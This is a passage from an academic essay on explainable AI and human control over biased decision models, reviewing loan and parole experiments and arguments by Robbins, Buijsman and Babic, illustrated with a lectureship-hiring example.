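Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested a very plain explanation in an experiment on loans, reported in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 350. Each participant read ten applications based on real loans and predicted whether each borrower would repay on time, with the help of a model that was biased against women. The model predicted timely repayment for three of the five men and only two of the five women.

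For some participants, the application stated the borrower's gender. For others, it named the borrower's university instead, and the model counted attendance at a women's college against applicants. In both versions, some participants saw a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the borrower. The figures came directly from the model's weights rather than from a post-hoc estimate. Goyal and colleagues measured whether participants thought the model was fair and compared how often they accepted applications from women and from men.

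When the chart included gender, participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. Yet compared with participants who saw no chart, they accepted fewer women and about as many men. Their decisions were still fairer than the model's, but the explanation had made them less fair.

Suppose, for example, that a woman's chart gives +3 for her job, −1 for the size of the loan and −3 for her gender. The total is −1, so the model predicts late repayment. Leaving out her gender would change the total to +2 and reverse the prediction. To correct the bias, a participant has to ignore the gender bar and add up the others. Some participants tried to ignore gender, but others only looked at the overall balance. One agreed with a prediction against a woman because she seemed to have "more negatives than positives", although the balance would have been positive without her gender.

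When the chart showed the university, participants did not become more likely to see the model as unfair, and they again accepted fewer women. Some adopted the model's bias as their own opinion. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." The chart correctly showed that the college had counted against her, but not that the college was a proxy for gender, so in this case the explanation itself was not informative enough.

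The explanations also increased the measured accuracy of the participants' decisions. Goyal and colleagues had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the biased model more closely produced more correct predictions. A bank that checked only accuracy would have judged the explanations a success.

### Telling people about the bias

After the first ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had accepted women at about 65 per cent of the rate for men. Some of the participants who had seen applicants' universities were also told which universities were mainly attended by women. The participants then judged ten more applications.

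Among participants without charts, learning both facts made the model seem less fair but did not make their decisions fairer. They knew that some women had been treated unfairly, but not which ones. Participants with charts could see when a women's college had lowered a particular applicant's score, and they accepted more women than before. Their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Every participant received some information about the bias before the second round, so some of this change may have come from practice.

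Even then, participants with both the chart and the information decided no more fairly than people who had neither. The information mostly undid the harm the chart had caused. Some participants could not remember which colleges were for women, and others deferred to the model despite what they had read. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A clearer explanation would not have changed that person's decision, because they already understood that the model might be discriminating.

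The participants in this online experiment were members of the public judging a handful of loans, with nothing at stake for the applicants. A loan officer with legal training might be quicker to reject a decision that was based on gender. But an officer who has to meet a manager's targets might also find it harder to overrule the model than the participants did.

### When overruling makes decisions less fair

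Noticing a bias can also lead people to overrule the wrong decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues, as described by Goyal and colleagues, found that people judged a model less fair when its explanations mentioned a protected characteristic. People who thought it less fair overruled it more often, sometimes making the outcome less fair. For example, someone who distrusts a model because it uses gender might reject its recommendation to give a woman a loan. How often people overrule a model is therefore a poor measure of their control over it.

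Goyal and colleagues describe another study, by Wang and colleagues, in which participants who had seen explanations made less fair decisions even after the researchers removed both the explanations and the predictions. If the same thing happens in a bank, switching off a biased model would not immediately undo its influence on staff.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more encouraging result for a different kind of explanation. They asked 48 people to decide whether to grant offenders parole alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a display of how biased the system was towards an ethnic group, in an order that varied between participants. The gap between each person's accuracy for black and for white offenders averaged 26.6 percentage points alone, 16.7 with recommendations and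 11.1 with both, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent.

But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the displays, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased participant might be right 60 per cent of the time about both black and white offenders. If she judges four of each, she may well get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. If her decisions are independent, her average gap will be about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32.

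Daish and colleagues found a pattern close to this. They say that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the calculation suggests that chance could account for the whole improvement. The displays were also simulated and unrelated to whether a recommendation was correct, so participants could not have used them to identify incorrect recommendations. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would show whether any benefit remains.

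### Poor explanations or useless understanding

Buijsman argues that the disappointing results do not count against explanations as such. In several of these studies, participants were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. On most philosophical accounts, someone who grasps an explanation of a thing can predict it better, so he concludes that these participants had not come to understand the system. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how understanding it would affect their decisions.

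This is more than an excuse for a failed method, because it relies on a test that is separate from the quality of the decisions. It also fits the people whom SHAP's explanations confused, and perhaps the clinicians who saw highlighted bones, but not the participants who saw gender in the bar chart. Those participants understood the one fact they needed to object, and many said the model was unfair, but as a group they still made less fair decisions than people without the chart. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether the participants could predict the model's answers, so Buijsman could reply that their understanding was incomplete. But if people must be able to predict a model in full before they can reject a decision based on gender, they need far more than the principle of explicability usually requires.

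Buijsman also argues that because giving and following reasons takes effort, people would probably not bother to do it in everyday life if it did not improve their decisions. However, people also give reasons to persuade others, whether or not they are right.

An experiment could test his reading by making sure that some participants understand the model before they use it. The researchers might take a loan model that consists of a few rules, one of which wrongly refuses applicants from certain districts, and randomly assign people to three kinds of preparation:

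- Some study the rules until they can predict the model's answer to nine out of ten new applications.
- Some spend the same time on applications with post-hoc explanations of the usual kind.
- Some spend the same time on applications and the model's answers, with no rules or explanations.

The researchers would test how well all participants can predict the model's answers, since people might work out its rules on their own. Participants would then decide the same new applications, before and after seeing the model's answers. They would also say which considerations they thought the model had used and whether these were acceptable.

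If the people who had studied the rules overruled more of the wrongful refusals but no more of the correct ones, that would support Buijsman's reading. If they could predict the model but decided no better, poor explanations could not be the whole problem. Their comments would then show whether they had overlooked the district rule or had seen it and let the refusals stand. The bank could train officers who overlook the rule to look for it, but officers who see the rule and still defer to the model may need clearer authority to overrule it, or a duty to justify each refusal in their own words.

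Until someone runs such an experiment, Buijsman's outcome-based argument is only partly established. He is right that a more accurate system can fail to improve decisions, or even make them worse. The evidence that explanations would fix this comes mainly from tasks in which people could check the answer directly. Buijsman's practical advice depends less on this evidence. He suggests using opaque systems in supporting roles, where a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. He also suggests avoiding systems that more or less make the decision and leave a person to check it.

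## Knowing a model's reasons and deciding which reasons count

Suppose a university department receives 120 applications for a lectureship. A model trained on the university's earlier hires scores each applicant and ranks Ines above Marek. The hiring committee also gets a complete and accurate explanation that the model ranked Ines higher because she has the higher h-index, a measure of publications and citations. Half of the committee members think the h-index should count, and the other half would rather read the candidates' work. They can't determine from the explanation which half is right.

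### Epistemic and normative control

The committee has epistemic control, meaning it has the information needed to see what the recommendation was based on. It does not yet have normative control, which requires that people settle which considerations ought to decide the case and that the decision follow those considerations.

Robbins draws a similar contrast in different terms. In 2019 he concluded that the reason for making AI explainable is epistemic and "not a moral obligation". In his dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), he warns that people who leave value judgements to machines lose control "over moral decision-making in particular". He comes closest to the idea of normative control in a short conference paper, *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), where he fears that people will lose control over "what descriptive content grounds evaluative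 classifications", that is, over which facts make someone a good candidate or a suspicious person. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses "epistemic control" differently, to mean the control that scientists have over research with machine learning, and treats it as a matter of degree.

A person can have either kind of control without the other. An official who understood Robodebt's income averaging could see how it had produced each debt, but could not change the rule unless someone with authority listened. A bank that writes its own lending rules into a program has decided which reasons count, even if no loan officer looks at any of the program's decisions.

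The argument that explanations provide only epistemic control runs as follows:

1. To have normative control over a decision, people must settle which considerations ought to decide it.
2. An explanation, however accurate, states which considerations the model used.
3. The fact that a model used a consideration does not settle whether it ought to count.
4. Therefore, an explanation by itself does not give anyone normative control.

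Premise 3 applies David Hume's point that statements about what is the case do not by themselves establish what ought to be. The lectureship model learned from earlier committees, so its use of the h-index shows at most that those committees favoured candidates with a high one. The present committee may want to break with that practice. Amazon, for example, had good reason to break with its past hiring. According to a 2018 Reuters report that Robbins cites, it scrapped a recruiting tool that was biased against women.

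### When nobody knows whether a reason is good

The second half of the Catch-22 dilemma concerns decisions for which people do not know which considerations are acceptable, so an explanation cannot justify the decision. Robbins's several examples differ in what it would take to find out whether a consideration is good.

The easiest case is the eye colour that a diagnostic model treats as a sign of a disease, because doctors can test whether it is one. Suppose they examine 1,000 patients and find the disease in 30 of the 200 with that eye colour (15 per cent) and 40 of the other 800 (5 per cent). If other hospitals find the same difference, and nothing that doctors already measure accounts for it, doctors can accept eye colour as a consideration. They can settle the question this way because they agree on what a diagnosis is for. But an insurer might want to use the same figures to charge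 people with that eye colour more, and the study could not establish whether it should.

Robbins also imagines a program that makes a modern painting and explains every brushstroke. People do not agree on which considerations justify a brushstroke, so nobody could use the explanation to reject one. Robbins accepts that a painter might still learn from the explanation. Critics could not collect data to settle which considerations count, as the doctors did, because they do not agree on what a brushstroke should achieve.

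People disagree about what hiring should aim for, and hiring decisions have serious consequences. In 2025 Robbins argued that it is a mistake to expect even epistemic value from an explanation of a hiring model's output. When a committee member proposes a criterion, the others ask why it matters, and the member has to defend it. A model can only identify the criterion, so it would add one more suggestion to the committee's discussion, biased towards whatever got people hired in the past.

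This seems too strict, because a suggestion can be worth discussing even if its source cannot defend it. The eye colour was such a suggestion. Suppose the explanations for all 120 applicants show that the model treats one extra publication as worth two years of teaching. If it learned this from earlier committees, the present members may be surprised at how little teaching has counted and decide to change that. They could also test part of their disagreement by checking whether past applicants' h-index predicted how much they later published. No test would tell the members whether to care more about publications than about teaching, but the explanations would show them that earlier committees had in effect already made that choice.

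People may also be able to judge some of the reasons in an explanation but not others. Suppose the explanation of Marek's low score lists his age, his lack of a doctorate and his h-index. The committee can reject age as a reason, and it can accept the lack of a doctorate if the advertisement required one. It is in the position Robbins describes only for the h-index.

### Outputs that people can check

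Robbins's 2025 paper sorts AI outputs by whether people can verify them. He compares two questions he might ask his daughter. If she says she has cleaned her room, he can go and look. If she says school was great, he cannot check, so he might ask what made it great. On this basis he distinguishes four kinds of output:

- *Outputs that a third party can verify.* Anyone can look at a photograph to see whether it shows a cat, and a biopsy shows whether a mole is malignant.
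- *Moves in a game.* The result shows whether they were good. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves was so unusual that its estimated chance of being played was 1 in 10,000. Observers thought it strange at first and brilliant later in the game.
- *Ideals.* These are outputs such as "the best candidate", which nobody can verify.
- *Generated text and images.* People can and should verify the claims in a text, but the text itself is neither correct or incorrect. It succeeds if it serves its purpose.

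When people can check a model's output, they don't need an explanation to have control over it. Robbins argues that a doctor who can order a biopsy to check a diagnosis already has all the control that an explanation was supposed to give her. Researchers or chess players might still learn something from an explanation.

Checking a model's output can replace an explanation only if someone does it before acting on the output. Doctors, for example, can verify a prediction that a patient will die within a year only after they have chosen the treatment.

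Robbins treats both loan refusals and the choice of a best candidate as impossible to verify, but the two cases differ. Whether a refused applicant would have repaid is a question of fact, though the bank never learns the answer. The department likewise can observe how Ines does in the job but not how Marek would have done. Even if its members knew how both would have done, however, those who value teaching and those who value research could still disagree about who was better. An explanation might show that the bank had used a wrong debt figure, but it could not settle the department's disagreement.

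Robbins says that people have to evaluate the considerations behind an ideal, because nobody can check the ideal against a separate result. This is a reason to want an accurate explanation, since without one the committee has nothing to evaluate. He still concludes that explainable AI has no ethical value, but mainly because he doubts that anyone can check post-hoc explanations. That doubt does not count against readable models, which he leaves out of the paper. What a model used can differ from what ought to count, so an explanation is not enough for normative control, though it may still contribute to it.

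### What an explanation adds to existing norms

Supporters of the principle of explicability can accept that an explanation is not enough. Floridi and colleagues placed explicability alongside the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which require doctors to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. They meant it to enable people to follow the other four. An explanation does not supply those principles, but it would be hard to tell whether a model's decision violates them without one. Jonathan Adams defended this enabling role in 2023, and Herzog likewise values explanations for supporting patients' autonomy and fair treatment.

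Often the norms are already in place. When a loan officer reads that a refusal depended on the applicant's race, the law and her bank's rules already forbid considering race, so she lacked only the information. If she also has the authority to grant the loan, the explanation completes her normative control over this decision. Existing norms also rule out height and star signs, which Robbins uses alongside race as examples of bad considerations. The argument has more force when people disagree about whether a consideration should count, as with the h-index, or about how much weight an accepted one should have.

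The loan officer also may not be the right person to decide which reasons count. If every officer set her own standards, two applicants with the same income and debts could get different answers depending on who read the file. A legislature, a profession or the bank's board may be better placed to set the standards. The officer then has to make sure that each decision complies with them, and for that she mostly needs information.

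When no norm exists, an explanation may make its absence harder to notice. A committee that reads "h-index +12, teaching −4" might think these numbers show how much research and teaching ought to count, when they only describe what the model did.

### Reasons that a person can make her own

Some philosophers want systems to give reasons that a person can adopt or reject, not just a list of inputs. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a manager, Herbert, follows a biased system's advice to reject a job applicant, April. If the system's stated reason had been that April lacked a licence the job requires, Herbert could have checked her application, agreed that the licence matters and rejected her for that reason. The reason would then have been his own, and he could have defended it to her.

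*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects that current methods cannot supply reasons in the full sense. Anyone who explains a decision by reasons must be able to say why the decision-maker thought those reasons were good, for instance why the licence mattered to her. The decision-maker must also have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Opaque models and the software that explains them meet neither condition. The paper recommends treating the software's results as closer to causal explanations, because users who take them for reasons may expect too much of them and rely too heavily on the system.

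In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. They argue that asserting something is an action, so only a moral agent, who can be responsible for her actions, can give reasons or evaluate them. If machines cannot be responsible for anything, they cannot do either.

Even if both objections are correct, Herbert can adopt a fact as his reason, wherever he learned of it. Someone who learns from a smoke detector that there is smoke in the corridor has a good reason to leave the building, even though the detector is not a moral agent. Similarly, April's missing licence is a reason to reject her, and Herbert can confirm that it is missing.

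But Herbert would not learn why the system recommended rejecting her. It may have done so because she is a black woman, and her missing licence may just be a true fact that supports the same result. If the system mentioned missing licences only for black women, Herbert could discriminate against them and have a good reason every time. A reason he can adopt helps him justify his decision, but Baum and colleagues also wanted him to be able to discover the discrimination. To do that, he needs the reason that determined the system's recommendation.

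### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, not an explanation. In their view, an explanation must give motivating reasons, which post-hoc methods fail to do. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can supply by moral argument even if the model is opaque. They compare this to an American appeal court, which normally reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without asking what really motivated her.

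Two of their examples show that explaining a model may settle little. In one, a hospital uses a model to predict when patients will die. Whether the hospital should tell them is a question about their dignity and autonomy, which an explanation of how the model made the prediction would not answer. In the other, a simple program ranks people who need an organ, and it is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody would trust this program, because everyone can understand how it ranks people.

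To justify a real waiting list, Babic and colleagues would consider how badly each patient needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed, and might rule out using race, whatever the consequences. They would also look at the resulting list. In an extreme case, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the other 50 go to young black patients in good health. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this list to Tom, a black patient in 57th place. They consider the possibility that a lottery decided the order, but they think a lottery is normally the wrong way to allocate organs.

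This possibility shows that a justification can depend on an explanation. There are about 10²⁹ ways to distribute 50 white and 50 black patients over 100 places, so a fair lottery would almost never put all the white patients first. Tom should not believe there was a lottery unless someone can show him how the hospital drew the list. People can justify a decision by its procedure only if they know what the procedure was, and with an opaque model they know only part of it.

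Justifying only the decision itself has a different weakness, because good reasons often support more than one option, as Kozlovski points out. If Ines and Marek are both defensible choices, the department can justify either. A model that preferred the man in every such pair would pass each individual review, although comparing many decisions would reveal the bias. Babic and colleagues examine the pattern of outcomes, so their proposal works better for judging a system as a whole than for answering one rejected applicant.

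They treat justification as a task for people and are sceptical of attempts to automate it. Someone therefore has to make sure that people settle the moral questions before a model does by default. There are several proposals for how to arrange this.

### Keeping evaluative outputs from machines

Robbins wants people to control which decisions they give to machines. In 2020 he distinguished three kinds of output that software might produce from a photograph. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptive. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thick evaluative terms, which describe and evaluate at once. "Bad" is a thin evaluative term, which evaluates the man but barely describes him. Robbins would restrict machines to descriptive outputs. Software could label someone "solitary" and "loitering", and a human would decide whether that made him suspicious. If she called him suspicious only because he was black,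 she would be accountable for it.

Robbins gives four reasons for this restriction in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025). Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and they might change people's values. People also judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which current AI cannot provide. In the announcement of a 2022 talk, *What Machine’s Shouldn’t Do*, he had already generalized the point about measurement, saying that people should delegate a decision to a machine only if they can, in principle, show that it works.

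Describing behavior is hard to separate from evaluating it. "Loitering" suggests that the person has no good reason to be there, and someone waiting there for a friend is not loitering. "Standing still for ten minutes" would be more neutral. Developers also have to choose which facts the software reports. A guard who learns only that a man is loitering in a ski mask will judge him differently from a guard who also learns that it is snowing.

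A descriptive output can also rest on bad grounds. "This applicant will miss a payment within a year" does not evaluate anyone, and a bank can test such predictions on the borrowers it accepts. The restriction seems to allow these predictions, even if the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race. Robbins would probably still exclude them from loan decisions, because refusing a loan requires an explanation. But then the need for an explanation protects the applicant, rather than the distinction between descriptive and evaluative outputs.

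### Confining a system to a known setting

Robbins also proposes envelopment, the subject of *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), which means constraining a system so that it can do its job despite its limited abilities. A dishwasher could not clean up a kitchen, but it washes plates well inside a closed box that engineers have designed around what it can do. According to Robbins's dissertation, people need to know five things about an AI system to envelop it: its training data, its expected inputs, its possible outputs, its purpose and the boundaries within which it should operate.

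Developers can provide all of this for an opaque model. For a mole classifier, they might state that they trained it on photographs of light skin, that it expects close-up pictures taken in a clinic, that it returns "malignant" or "harmless", and that it is meant to select moles for biopsy. A hospital that reads this has a reason not to use the classifier on patients with dark skin until someone has tested it on them.

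Envelopment controls where people use a system, but not which considerations the system uses there. A loan model could stay within its boundaries and still penalise applicants for where they live. Robbins's dissertation lists an envelope as only one of four necessary conditions for meaningful human control of AI in counter-terrorism. The others are that the collection of training data respects liberal democratic values, that the people the system is meant to protect help legitimise its tasks, and that nobody uses it to produce outputs that require an explanation.

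### Giving opaque AI a supporting role

Buijsman advises using opaque AI in roles where people can still explain the final decision without citing the AI. This would not ban every opaque system from high-risk settings. He concedes that if such a system leads to better results, although people find it hard to rely on it appropriately, the argument from outcomes does not count against it. But he thinks organisations have good reason to avoid systems whose output is close in content to the final decision.

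The output "Reject Marek" is very close to the department's decision. "Marek has taught a course for 200 students" is further from it, and a committee member can confirm this in his application and cite it without mentioning the software. A forecast of how many papers Marek will publish falls between the two. Robbins's restriction might allow the forecast because it is descriptive. But if the department simply hired whoever had the highest forecast, it could explain Marek's rejection only by citing the forecast, so the system would fail Buijsman's test.

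The test has a weakness, because people can give reasons that did not determine their choice. A member who has seen a low score for Marek may read his work less generously and then explain her vote by a weak chapter in it. She does not mention the score, but without it she might have voted for him. The loan experiments show that this can happen, since some participants adopted a biased model's view of a women's college as their own opinion. The department can reduce the risk by asking members to write down their judgement before they see any output.

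### The lectureship under each arrangement

Suppose the department wants a shortlist of six from its 120 applicants, and a member needs 20 minutes to read an application. Without software, each member spends 40 hours reading. The three proposals might work as follows, with invented but plausible times:

| Arrangement | What the software does | Reading time per member |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluative outputs | Lists degrees, courses taught and publications for all 120 | 12 minutes each, 24 hours |
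| Envelopment | Scores the 90 applicants with a standard academic career | 50 applications in full, about 17 hours |
| Supporting role | Points out evidence against a member's first judgement | 25 minutes each, 50 hours |

If the software only lists facts, the members compare Ines and Marek themselves. They give up whatever skill the model might have had in picking candidates, and their own prejudices remain. The list may also influence them more than they realise. It can include an h-index more easily than the quality of an argument, so the members who would rather read the candidates' work may lose the dispute because their colleagues have less time to read it.

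Envelopment saves the most time. The department uses the score only for the 90 applicants who resemble the university's earlier hires. The committee reads the 20 of them with the highest scores, along with the 30 other applicants whose careers the model was not trained on. It rejects the remaining 70 unread. If Marek is one of them, he may have lost the job because of his h-index before anyone discussed whether it should count. The committee could read a random sample of the 70 to check whether it agrees with the scores, but this would take more time and probably not help Marek. The committee would also have to explain why applicants with unusual careers got a human reader and he did not.

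Suppose a committee member marks Marek down for a lack of teaching. In the supporting role, the software might show her that page nine of his application mentions a course he designed. She can turn to the page and change her mind. If the committee still rejects him, it can give him reasons that refer only to his application and the other candidates. But this arrangement takes longer than using no software, and an employer with thousands of applicants may be unwilling to pay for it. If the software chooses which applications people read, the employer will be unable to explain the rejection of the unread ones without citing the software.

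Under all three arrangements, the committee still has to decide what to do about the h-index. It would be best to decide before anyone sees a score or a name, because members who already have a favourite may choose the criterion that suits that candidate. If the members cannot agree, they could vote, or give research and teaching equal weight and say so in the advertisement.
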